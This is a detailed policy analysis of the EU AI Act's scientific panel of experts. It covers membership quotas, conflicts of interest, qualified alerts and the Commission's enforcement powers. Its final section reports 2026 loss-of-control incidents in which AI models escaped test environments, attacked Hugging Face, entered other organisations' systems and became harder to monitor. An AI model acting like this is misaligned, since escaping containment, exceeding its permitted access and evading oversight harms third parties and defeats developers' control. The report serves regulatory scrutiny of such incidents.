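| Give contributors access to providers' documents until 30 days after the task | Access for contributors, but no fixed period |
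| Publish declarations of interests within two weeks | Publication "without undue delay" |
| Publish the attendance, agenda, minutes and conclusions of hearings | Attendance and conclusions only |
| Name the technical fields that the panel must cover | No, but the 2025 call lists eight fields |
| Replace dismissed members through a fresh call | Reserve list first, fresh call "where necessary" |
| Consult civil society, academia and industry on every opinion and alert | No, hearings are optional |
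| Publish alerts without identifying the model or provider | No |
| Publish the panel's priorities and the experts assigned to each task | No |
| Publish a summary of the Office's decision on each alert | No |

A match does not prove that the institute persuaded the Commission, which may have had other reasons. The last three rows matter most for independence. The lower voting threshold makes it easier for the panel to warn the Office, but outsiders are not guaranteed to learn about a warning or how the Office responded.

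### The quotas

The Commission must fill at least four-fifths of the panel's seats with nationals of the 27 Member States or of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to both the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) and the European Economic Area. Each of these 30 countries should have at least one national on the panel and no more than three.

On a panel of 60, at least 48 seats (four-fifths) must go to nationals of the participating European countries, which leaves at most 12 for others, including Americans, Britons and the Swiss. If each of the 30 participating countries fills its one guaranteed seat, 18 of the 48 remain for second and third nationals, and the Commission may also give Europeans any of the other 12. It may leave a country without its guaranteed seat if no applicant from there meets the criteria, or if filling the seat would leave important fields without enough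 experts. When two candidates are equally qualified, it must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender.

The European Commission's list of panel members contains 49 nationals of the participating countries, which is close to the minimum, and 11 others. All 27 Member States have at least one member, as do Iceland and Norway, but Liechtenstein has none. Seven countries have the maximum of three members: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden.

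Kai Zenner, who runs Axel Voss's office in the European Parliament, objected to the quotas while the Commission was still choosing the panel. Zenner (2025) writes in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that Member States, which had to approve the implementing regulation, used this power to press the Commission for national seats. He doubts that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus can each supply someone ready to deal with the most advanced models. He thinks earlier European expert groups had too many AI generalists who were close to public debates but far from the technology. He wanted the Commission to use the exception and look for specialists, including people in their 20s and 30s who do hands-on work.

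Zenner is right that quotas can only narrow the field, but it is less clear how much they weakened the panel. Of the 60 seats, 29 went to the first national of a participating country, but the Commission would have chosen many of these people anyway. For example, Ó hÉigeartaigh is the only Irish member, and the members wanted him as their chair. The ceiling may have done as much harm as the guarantee, since a fourth German specialist was unlikely to get a seat however good she was.

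The quotas also count experts by nationality rather than by where they work, which makes them easier to fill with specialists. Of the three Italians, only Walter Quattrociocchi lives and works in Italy, while the other two work at Oxford and Cambridge, according to Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI*. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany announced the appointment of three researchers to the panel. They are Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese nationals, so they count towards the 12 remaining seats.

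One argument for geographic balance is that the panel also helps national authorities, and an expert who knows a country's language and institutions may be more useful to its regulator than a more famous one who doesn't. Governments may also accept an unwelcome finding more readily if their own nationals helped produce it. This argument is weaker for nationals who left long ago. The Future of Life Institute also argued for the four-fifths rule on the grounds that it lets the panel recruit abroad while guaranteeing that European experts have enough votes to decide on an alert.

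Quotas that give 30 countries a claim to a seat also make it a little harder for the Commission to fill the panel with people who share its views. But national governments may gain some of the influence the Commission loses. Applicants could submit a statement from a national public authority attesting to their expertise, and Zenner warned the Commission not to trust Member States' recommendations blindly.

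### Ten months without a panel

The Commission opened the call for experts on 16 June 2025, about seven weeks before the duties on new GPAI models began to apply. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) gave 14 September as the deadline. The appointments came more than eight months later, on 1 June 2026.

The European Commission's announcement gives no reason for the gap. The number of applicants may explain part of it. Zenner wrote of hundreds, while the University of Hamburg (2026), where the panel member Judith Simon is a professor, reports more than 1,000. Any administration would need months to check that many declarations of interests and then fit the best candidates into the quotas. But the number of applicants does not explain the late start. The Commission adopted the regulation on the panel seven months after the AI Act entered into force,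 and took another three months to open the call.

During the gap, nobody could send the Office a qualified alert. The practical damage was limited because the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until August 2026, but the Office had to prepare most of its enforcement work without the advisers the Act provides for. I have seen no sign that anyone wanted the panel to be late.

### The sixty members

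Most of the panel's members are academics. One of them, Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a professor at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Two of his colleagues there and two former members of the centre also sit on the panel, according to the University of Cambridge. Ten panel members belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, according to the network itself (ELLIS, 2026).

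A smaller group comes from organisations that test AI models or study their dangers, the sort of specialists Zenner had asked for. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, both of which test models for dangerous behaviour. Mantas Mazeika, one of the two Lithuanians, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit (CAIS, 2026).

People who have worked together may share assumptions, and some of these organisations exist because their founders believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic. This is a possible source of bias unrelated to industry or the Commission. But the panel is not uniform. Quattrociocchi, who studies how information spreads online, told Key4biz that the aim was not to set regulation against innovation, and that a central question was how to measure whether a system is reliable enough for the task people give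 it. A single network would also struggle to win a vote alone on a panel of 60.

### Ties to AI developers

The regulation forbids members from working for an AI provider during their term, or having a contract with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The call omits this condition and appears to ban all contracts, which, read literally, would exclude anyone with a paid chatbot subscription. The regulation's version is more practical, but someone must judge which contracts could affect a member's independence, and the secretariat manages conflicts of interest.

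Members must also declare interests that do not disqualify them, and the Commission publishes these declarations alongside their biographies. The form in the call covers jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and seats on advisory bodies over the past five years. It also covers research support and current investments above a certain amount. Members must also disclose relevant circumstances of close family members.

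Outside testing is the closest to the panel's own work. Developers hire independent organisations, or give them early access, to look for dangerous behaviour in a model. A tester that publishes a highly critical report may lose its next contract or the access its research needs. This could make its staff too lenient with a customer's model, or too harsh with a competitor's. The ban on contracts may not apply, because the developer's contract is usually with the expert's employer, not the expert. The declaration form is broader and covers support for a member's research organisation.

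Excluding testers would still deprive the panel of useful experience. Testers have often studied models before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public version, and few academics get that chance. The AI Office faces the same problem when it considers who should evaluate models for their providers. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the Office held about evaluators' qualifications and independence.

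Past employment is another kind of tie. Miles Brundage, for instance, worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024. The ban applies from the time of application, so an expert could leave a developer one month and apply to the panel the next. A former employee may feel loyal to old colleagues, bear a grudge against them or still own shares. The regulation does not expressly forbid shareholdings, although a large one would be hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement of independence. But former employees also know things that are difficult to learn from outside, such as how a developer makes decisions under pressure and which of its safety documents its engineers use.

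Research funding is the most common tie in much of academic computer science, and probably the hardest to assess. A company may pay for a doctoral student or give a laboratory free computing time and ask for nothing in return, but the researcher may still avoid projects that would annoy the company. The form covers grants, sponsorships, fellowships and non-monetary support given to the member or their research organisation. A member at a large university could therefore have to list many gifts they never benefited from.

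The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wanted the Commission to keep all such conflicts off the panel. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter to Kilian Gross at DG CNECT, argues that AI companies have spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly. It quotes David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, as saying that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed" and must be eliminated. The letter also argues that if the panel is not objectively impartial, companies will be able to overturn decisions based on its advice, as a drug company did in a European case in March 2024.

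The legal argument is the strongest part of the letter. If the Commission restricted a developer's model on the advice of a rapporteur whose employer tests models for a rival, the developer's lawyers would read the rapporteur's declaration of interests before the technical evidence.

But the letter also quotes Jonathan Kanter, then the US government's chief competition lawyer, who said that it was "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert". If he was right, the strict ban it proposes would exclude a large part of the field. ICCL believed that the Commission could still find enough good people. The more than 1,000 applications for 60 seats make that plausible for the panel as a whole, but less so for narrow specialities such as testing whether a model can evade its developer's controls.

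Zenner proposed a compromise that would allow members with research grants or testing contracts, as long as a decent number of others had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group. This would work reasonably well when all 60 members vote, but not when three people write a report, because one member with a grant or contract could decide the result.

For those smaller groups, keeping conflicted members away from particular tasks seems better than keeping them off the panel. The regulation allows this by requiring the Commission to consider conflicts of interest when it assigns tasks. Similarly, members whom the Commission hires to evaluate a model must give up any panel task on which the evaluation could affect their impartiality. Outsiders can read every member's declaration, but they would struggle to check how these rules are applied because the regulation does not require the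 secretariat to publish who worked on which task. Such a requirement was among the Future of Life Institute's requests that the final text did not meet.

### Ties to the Commission

The rules on panel members, like those on outside evaluators, test for ties to AI providers but not to the Commission. ICCL treated public money as a safeguard, noting that the Commission and the Member States fund the best academics in their fields. This funding protects researchers from company influence, but it also means that some members may depend on EU grants. The form's section on research support is broad enough to cover these grants.

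Alessandro Abate, the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, is also on the European Commission's list of panel members, last updated on 5 November 2026. If he holds both posts, he belongs both to the Office and to the body that is supposed to warn it from outside. This could be useful, because he could explain the Office's needs to the panel and the panel's views to the Office. But as a panel member he would have to refuse instructions from people who may instruct him as an adviser. The simplest solution would be for him to stay out of the panel's votes on alerts and any task that involves judging the Office's own work.

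## What a qualified alert requires and what follows from it

The scientific panel's strongest power is sending a qualified alert, because a majority of its members can do so without a request from the Commission. The AI Office must evaluate every alert and decide whether to act on it, but neither the Office nor the rest of the Commission has to agree with it.

### Two grounds for an alert

Article 90 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, lets the panel send an alert on either of two grounds: that a GPAI model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the conditions in Article 51 for a GPAI model with systemic risk. The panel needs only "reason to suspect" that one of these grounds applies.

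The first ground is that a GPAI model, of any size, poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The Act does not define "concrete" or "identifiable", but they seem to rule out a general worry that AI is becoming too capable, so the panel would have to name a harm and explain how the model might cause it. "At Union level", also undefined, suggests a harm that one country's authorities could not contain. Evidence that a chatbot sold across the EU reliably guides novices through breaking into hospital networks would probably be enough.

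The second ground concerns classification as a model with systemic risk. A model can be classified this way either because it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced GPAI models, or because the Commission designates it. Read literally, the second ground cannot cover designation, because the panel would have to suspect that the Commission had already made its decision, which makes little sense. The European Commission's *Recital 163* page has a more sensible version, under which the panel may act when it suspects that a model meets criteria that "would lead to" classification.

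It is less clear whether an alert on the second ground must also describe a harm. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and present systemic risk as the Act separately defines it. Article 51 suggests otherwise, since it classifies a model as having systemic risk if it meets "any" of the listed conditions. But Article 52 lets a provider argue that its model presents no systemic risk despite its capabilities, which would make little sense if capabilities alone were enough. A careful panel would include some evidence of harm either way.

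"Reason to suspect" is a low standard. The Act sets a higher one in Article 93, under which an evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk. The lower standard makes sense for the panel because it cannot force a provider to show it anything. The panel must still give reasons, so a hunch is not enough. A test that other researchers can repeat or a series of similar incidents would be a good basis for an alert.

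The alert can be short. It must contain a point of contact at the provider, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons, and anything else the panel considers relevant, including information it gathered itself. The panel does not have to propose a remedy or hear from the provider before issuing the alert.

Both grounds apply only to general-purpose models, so they do not cover dangerous specialised ones. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses ESM3, a model trained on proteins, and the risk that such models could make it easier to develop bioweapons. The paper concludes that the Commission does not seem able to classify ESM3 as a model with systemic risk under the current rules, because parts of the Act are ambiguous and the Commission reads them narrowly in its guidelines. If a model like this does not count as general-purpose, the panel cannot send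 a valid alert about it, however worrying the evidence.

### Thirty-one votes and two weeks

Under Article 18 of the European Commission's 2025 Implementing Regulation on the panel, an alert needs "at least a simple majority of the members", which is 31 votes on a full panel of 60. Because the rule refers to members rather than votes cast, 25 votes to 10 would not be enough, and not voting has the same effect as voting against.

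The regulation does not specify whether members who step aside because of a conflict of interest still count towards the total used to calculate the majority. If ten members stepped aside because their employers had tested the model in question, the alert would need 31 of the remaining 50 votes (62%) with those members counted, or 26 without them. The wording favours counting them, since a member who sits out one vote is still a member. This would make alerts hardest to pass on the models that panel members know best, because those are the models they are most likely to have worked on.

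The panel's rules of procedure could settle the question. They must cover voting, and the regulation allows a silence procedure, in which members who do not object by a deadline count as agreeing, so members too busy to respond would help an alert pass. The rules could also make alerts harder to issue. The regulation lets the panel add "more specific procedures" for them, and the words "at least" arguably leave room for a higher threshold than a simple majority. That would be odd, given that the Commission dropped the qualified majority that was in its earlier draft. But the rules need the secretariat's agreement, and the Commission's web page on the panel did not mention any rules of procedure when it was last updated on 5 November 2026.

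The panel sends the alert through a secure interface that the AI Office provides. The interface must also allow for correcting, modifying, withdrawing and closing alerts. The regulation does not require the Office to acknowledge an alert, although the interface would presumably record when one arrives.

The Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to launch any measures under Articles 91 to 93. This is quick for a public authority, but the Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it. If the Office asks on day 10 and the panel answers on day 24, the two weeks start again and the decision is due on day 38. The Office can ask as often as it likes and faces no penalty for missing the deadline. It can also meet the deadline by sending the provider a few questions, because the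 two weeks apply to launching a measure, not to finishing an investigation.

If the Office decides to take no measures, it closes the alert. The regulation does not require it to explain why, although it must give reasons when it refuses a national authority's request for the panel's help. The EU Treaties require reasons for legal acts, so a lawyer might argue that the Office must also give reasons for closing an alert, but would first have to show that closing one is a legal act.

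When the Office launches a measure, the secretariat consults the panel's chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on it. They don't have to be the people who wrote the alert.

### Asking for documents with twenty votes

If the panel suspects a model but lacks enough evidence for an alert, Article 91(3) of the Act (European Commission, *Article 91*) lets it ask the Commission to send the provider a request for information and to share the answers. One third of the members, or 20 out of 60, must authorise the panel's request.

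Only a rapporteur the Commission has appointed for a task can make the request. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) lists alerts among the panel's tasks under Article 68(3), so preparing an alert should count as such a task. But members who start work on an alert on their own initiative may not have an appointed rapporteur, and the Commission is not obliged to appoint one.

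The AI Office then judges whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking account of the provider's trade secrets. Even if it decides that the request is both, it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission but does not have to. After the provider answers, the Office can still withhold the documents from the panel if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality.

| | Qualified alert | Request for information |
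|---|---|---|
| Votes needed on a panel of 60 | 31 | 20 |
| Who can start it | Any members | The rapporteur for a task |
| AI Office's deadline | Two weeks once complete | Two weeks once complete |
| Reasons for a refusal | Not required | Required |
| What the AI Board hears | Measures that the Office takes | All requests and decisions |

A panel request that the AI Office seek documents from a provider is a weaker instrument than a qualified alert, but it leaves a better record if the Office refuses. The Office must explain the refusal to the panel and include it in its regular reports to the AI Board, whereas it need not tell the Board that an alert it closed had existed. Panel members who expect resistance might therefore do well to ask for documents first.

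Another weakness of this route is that only the rapporteur and contributors, usually three people, may see the provider's documents. If the panel later votes on an alert based on those documents, at least 28 of the 31 members voting in favour will not have read the main evidence. They would have to trust the rapporteur's account, which may have to leave out confidential details. A member who doubts the account could reasonably abstain, which counts as a vote against.

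### What the Commission can do next

After an alert, the Commission must inform the Board before using its powers. It can then send the provider its own request for information, which does not depend on the 20-vote route. It can ask for the documents the provider must keep under the Act and anything else it needs to check compliance.

The AI Office can also evaluate the model itself after consulting the Board. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the Commission can demand access to the model through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model) or other means, including source code. It may also appoint outside experts, including panel members, to do the testing. An expert who helped write the alert would already know what to look for, but the provider would probably object that she had made up her mind.

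The Commission can then request measures under Article 93 of the AI Act. It can ask the provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act requires a prior evaluation only for requests to reduce a systemic risk. For a withdrawal, it requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". But a court would expect strong evidence for such a drastic step, so the Commission would be unwise to skip the evaluation.

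Designation is a separate power, and it subjects the provider to the additional duties in Article 55. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must also keep a public list of models with systemic risk, so outsiders can see which models have been designated even if they never see the alert that led to a designation.

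The Act links alerts to these powers inconsistently. The designation power in Article 52(4) and the evaluation power in Article 92 mention only alerts about a concrete risk, not those about classification. Yet Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* page shows that legislators wanted alerts to make the AI Office aware of models that might belong in the systemic-risk class, which one would expect the classification ground to do.

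The gap is mostly harmless for designation. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, and another provision on the European Commission's *Article 52* page lets it do so when it "becomes aware" of a model with systemic risk that the provider has not notified. An alert on either ground would make it aware. The gap is a bigger problem for evaluations, as the example below shows. The panel can avoid some of this problem by citing both grounds in the same alert whenever the evidence allows.

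An alert cannot lead directly to a fine. Even if the panel is right that a model is dangerous, the provider can be fined only if it has broken the Act or obstructed the Commission.

### A model just below the threshold

Suppose a company trains a model with 8×10^24 operations. This is easily enough for the model to count as a GPAI model, but only 80% of the threshold at which the law presumes high-impact capabilities. The company does not notify the Commission. Three university laboratories then test the model and find that it matches several models above the threshold at programming, answering biology questions and finding security flaws. Such a result is quite plausible, since better data and training methods let developers reach the same capabilities with fewer operations.

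The panel should first check whether the figure is right. Under Recital 111 of the Act, the total includes computation used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model before release. If the company left out 2.5×10^24 operations of this kind, the true total is 1.05×10^25 and the presumption applies. Twenty members could authorise a rapporteur to seek the training records. If the model turned out to be over the threshold, it would be classed as posing systemic risk unless the company successfully argued otherwise.

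If the figure is right, the Commission has to make the case itself. It would be easier to show that the model's capabilities are equivalent to high-impact ones than to show that they match those of the most advanced models. The models it matched in the tests may be two years old and well behind the current leaders, even though they used more than 10^25 operations. The company would say that matching them proves little. The panel could reply that the law presumes those older models to have high-impact capabilities, so a model that performs equally well should be treated the same way.

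To decide on equivalence, the Commission uses the criteria in SpringLex's *Annex XIII*. These are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the computation used in training, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its test results, its reach in the EU market and its number of registered users. The annex presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. If 12,000 have access in this case, the model's reach and test results favour designation, while its training computation counts slightly against it. The annex gives the criteria no weights, so the Commission could defend either conclusion.

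The panel now drafts an alert. It can rely on the laboratories' comparisons for the ground about classification. High scores are not enough for the ground about concrete risk, so the panel adds a demonstration that the model can find and exploit flaws in software that European hospitals use. The alert may fail at this stage if only 29 members vote for it, perhaps with several others abstaining because they have worked with the company.

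If it passes, the Office may ask for the laboratories' raw results before its two weeks are up. That would be reasonable, since test scores can depend heavily on how the testers prompt a model and which tools they give it. But the laboratories might take months to clear the data for release, and the Office would have no deadline in the meantime.

Suppose the Office gets the results, sends the company a request for information and finds the answers unconvincing. It would then want to test the model, but its power to investigate systemic risks covers only models "with systemic risk", and nobody has yet put this model in that class. The Commission may therefore have to designate the model before it can run the evaluation it needs to justify the designation.

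There are at least two ways around this. If the company's answers prove insufficient, the Office could evaluate whether the company has complied with the Act, including its duty to notify the Commission of a model with high-impact capabilities. That power covers all GPAI models. Alternatively, the Commission could designate the model based on the outside tests and evaluate it afterwards. The company could challenge either decision in court, and a cautious Commission lawyer might advise waiting for better evidence.

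A shortage of staff may slow the case further. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise GPAI models by 2030. In August 2026, the Office had less than half that number doing this work. It might have to evaluate larger models before one just below the threshold.

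The Commission could have designated this model without an alert, using the same public tests. In law, the alert therefore adds little beyond a decision within two weeks and a panel team to advise on any measure. It probably adds more in practice, because a majority of independent experts has judged the tests credible, which would help the Commission defend a designation in court. The alert also creates a dated record of what the Office knew, so the Commission could not claim that nobody had warned it if criminals later used the model against a hospital.

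### Whether an alert binds anyone

The Implementing Regulation obliges the AI Office to evaluate an alert and reach a decision, though the Office may decide to do nothing. An alert imposes no duties on the provider, and under Article 90(2) the Commission "may" use its powers after receiving one but does not have to. Although Recital 163 has stronger wording, describing alerts "which trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", a recital can help to interpret an article but not override it.

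There are good reasons for leaving the outcome to the Commission. The panel acts on suspicion, without hearing the provider, and its members do not answer to voters or bear the consequences of their mistakes. If 31 votes were enough to trigger an investigation, a provider's rivals would also have a strong motive to influence the panel. These reasons support the Commission's power to refuse an investigation more strongly than they support letting it refuse without an explanation.

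Several other bodies could press the Commission to act on an alert, but nobody is publicly known to have tried. The Commission's account of the panel's November 2026 meeting does not mention an alert. Some of the procedures these bodies could use are old and their general limits are well known, but how they would apply to alerts is mostly guesswork.

The AI Board is the closest of these bodies. Article 66 of the Act lets it give the Commission opinions on qualified alerts, and its own rules of procedure let it do so on its own initiative. An opinion would not bind the Commission, but a critical one from a majority of governments would be awkward to ignore. However, the Board may never learn of an alert that the Office closes. The panel's chair could perhaps tell the Board informally, if the confidentiality rules allow it.

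National authorities can do slightly more. They can ask the Commission to use its powers over GPAI models where this is necessary and proportionate to help with their own work, according to Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Companies that build on a model have a separate right to complain, according to the European Commission's page on downstream providers. They must allege that the model's provider has broken its duties, so a complaint would not work against a dangerous model whose provider has followed the rules. Either route could bring the same facts back to the Office after it has closed an alert.

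Publication would help all of these bodies, as well as journalists and researchers. The secretariat must publish an alert only if it counts as one of the panel's opinions. The duty covers opinions given as part of the panel's tasks under Article 68(3), and alerting the Office is one of those tasks, which favours publication. But another article of the same regulation refers separately to tasks under Article 68(3) and Article 90, as if they were different. The Commission would also have a fair reason to keep an alert secret while it investigates, especially if the text explains how to misuse the model. That reason becomes much weaker once the Office has closed the alert.

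The European Parliament can question Commissioners in writing and at hearings. A quarter of its members can ask it to set up a committee of inquiry into suspected maladministration. It can also dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, though that would be far out of proportion to a dispute about one model. None of these powers lets the Parliament order the Office to test anything, but a Commissioner who expects hostile questions may want to be able to say more than that the alert is closed.

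The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, is easier to reach. Any EU citizen or resident, which would include most panel members, can complain without having a personal stake in the matter. The Ombudsman could examine whether the Office missed its deadline, asked for information just to gain time, or should have explained its decision. She would find it much harder to judge the technical question of whether a model is dangerous, and her recommendations do not bind the Commission.

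The last resort is an action for failure to act under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The applicant must first call on the institution to act. If the institution does not define its position within two months, the applicant has another two months to sue. The action is fairly well suited to a complete alert that the Office leaves undecided. It is of little use once the Office has closed an alert, because closing it arguably defines the Office's position. Someone would then have to ask the court to annul the closure, and would first have to persuade it that closing an alert has legal effects it can review.

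The other problem is standing, because individuals and companies can sue only over an act that the institution should have addressed to them, or that would concern them directly and individually. The panel has no legal personality, and its members would struggle to show that a decision about somebody else's model concerns them directly and individually. A hospital that fears a cyberattack would also struggle, because it would be in much the same position as every other hospital. The AI Act doesn't give the panel a right comparable to the one complainants have in competition law. There, the courts let a complainant with a legitimate interest demand a reasoned decision, even though the Commission need not investigate every complaint.

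A Member State government that learned of a neglected alert could sue the Commission without showing that the matter concerns it directly, and so could the Parliament. Even if they won, the court could require the Commission only to do what the law obliges it to do, which is to decide whether to act on the alert. The Commission could comply by deciding not to act.

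## The response to the 2026 loss-of-control incidents

The AI Office and the scientific panel faced their first practical test in the second half of 2026. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. More than 700 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered another organisation's systems. According to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), OpenAI models had already escaped from a test in May, and Google disclosed in September that one of its models had entered three companies' systems.

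The Commission calls these events loss-of-control incidents because the models acted outside the limits their developers had set. The largest were soon in the news, so the Office did not need a qualified alert to learn of them. It was less clear what the Commission would do and whether the panel would press it to do more.

### From general questions to specific ones

On 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, senior officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

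In the last week of August, Virkkunen announced that the Commission had used the new powers for the first time, sending requests for information to more than 30 companies (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She later said that about 10 developers of the most advanced models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had received questions about security, and about 20 companies had received questions about copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Roughly two-thirds of the requests therefore had little to do with loss of control.

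In the security requests, the Office asked how companies protect their models, use outside experts to test them and monitor them after release. It also sent guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. Going by Virkkunen's description, the Office asked about general practice and did not ask any company to account for a particular incident.

The Commission's public statements were blunter. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Five days later Commission President Ursula von der Leyen cited the escapes in her State of the Union address. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that she wanted development of the most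 advanced models to slow down and said she would invite the leading companies to discuss how.

Given their President's statements, officials in the Office had little reason to play down the incidents. But the case is a weak test of their independence, because the companies were American and the incidents suited a policy the Commission already had. In the same speech, von der Leyen called for Europe to have its own AI capabilities, and Virkkunen told TVN24 that the most important thing was to speed up work on European models. Fear of American retaliation, however, was a reason for restraint. A finding against a European developer would be stronger evidence of independence, as would a finding that one of the American companies had done nothing wrong, since the Commission's leaders had already implied the opposite.

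Virkkunen met the panel in a special session on 9 October. According to the European Commission, the agenda covered the incidents, recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build more capable successors) and the "monitorability" of models (how well people can follow what a model is doing). Punto Informatico reports that in her speech she mentioned incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at independent organisations that evaluate models. The last group may have been a delicate subject, since some panel members work for organisations that test models.

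Press reports in October may have presented the Commission's August requests, by then six weeks old, as a new step. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays more of that report, including that the AI Office sent its requests because it found the documents both companies had voluntarily handed over insufficient. But in a speech in Dublin the same day, Virkkunen said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring, which were the topics of the August requests. "Investigating" was also imprecise, since Virkkunen was still describing investigations as a possible later step in November.

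The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic its questions about the incidents themselves on Friday 6 November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents they had had, which ones had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to a summary of press coverage in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission says the panel contributed questions to these requests after the special meeting.

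By then almost four months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face, and three since the Commission gained its powers. The delay was partly because the Office had few staff for this work, already held some documents from both companies, and was still analysing the replies to the August requests in November. But it did not need to wait for replies from ten companies before asking two of them how many incidents they had had.

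Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the Office as the Act requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not report the escape in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

That omission could become a clear test of the Commission's willingness to act, because checking whether a report arrived would not take months of engineering. The Commission had made no public finding of a breach when Hardwareluxx described the requests. The Commission may have a fair reason to be lenient, since the omission dates from the year when the Office had promised to treat signatories of the Code of Practice as acting in good faith. OpenAI might also argue that it had nothing to report, because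 the Act did not cover the test.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". Several of the incidents happened during tests, and at least some of the models may not have been on sale, so the companies could claim the exemption.

The Commission rejects this, but its representatives have given at least two different reasons. The first, which the Commission gave Soares, is that the duties of providers of the most advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. The second depends on the consequences. An official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission would not apply the rules during the testing phase, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment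 and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Regnier similarly said in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express, that the Commission could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" against a provider whose loss of control affects the internal market.

If the Act's duties apply throughout a model's life, OpenAI had to secure its test environment before anything went wrong, and the Commission can ask whether it did. If they apply only once a model escapes, OpenAI arguably had no duty under the Act to prevent the escape. The Commission could then demand a report and a remedy, but it would struggle to fine a company for careless containment.

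Critics doubt both versions. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator on the Act, argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". They want the EU to revive its shelved plans for liability rules on AI, so they have a reason to stress the gap. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there is no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as placing a product on the market.

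The Act's definitions support the critics. A provider is someone who develops a model and places it on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use as part of a business. A model that breaks into another company's servers affects the market, but nobody has supplied it. The exception for real-world testing does not obviously help the Commission either. The Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and that definition is hard to apply to an escape from a laboratory.

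The wording of the duties is more favourable to the Commission. The systemic risks covered by Article 55 include those that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its sale and use. The duty to notify the Commission of a model that will cross the compute threshold can also apply before release. It would be odd for legislators to mention risks from development if a company could ignore them until it started selling the model. The Commission can also argue that the exemption protects testing, and that an attack on an outside company is no longer a test, whatever the developer intended.

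The Commission's case is therefore strongest for a model that was already on sale in the EU while its developer was still testing it, and probably good for one that the developer later released there. It is weakest for an internal model that never reached the EU market. This may be one reason the Commission asked in November which models had caused the incidents. According to Cornelißen, it had declined in September to say which versions were available in the EU.

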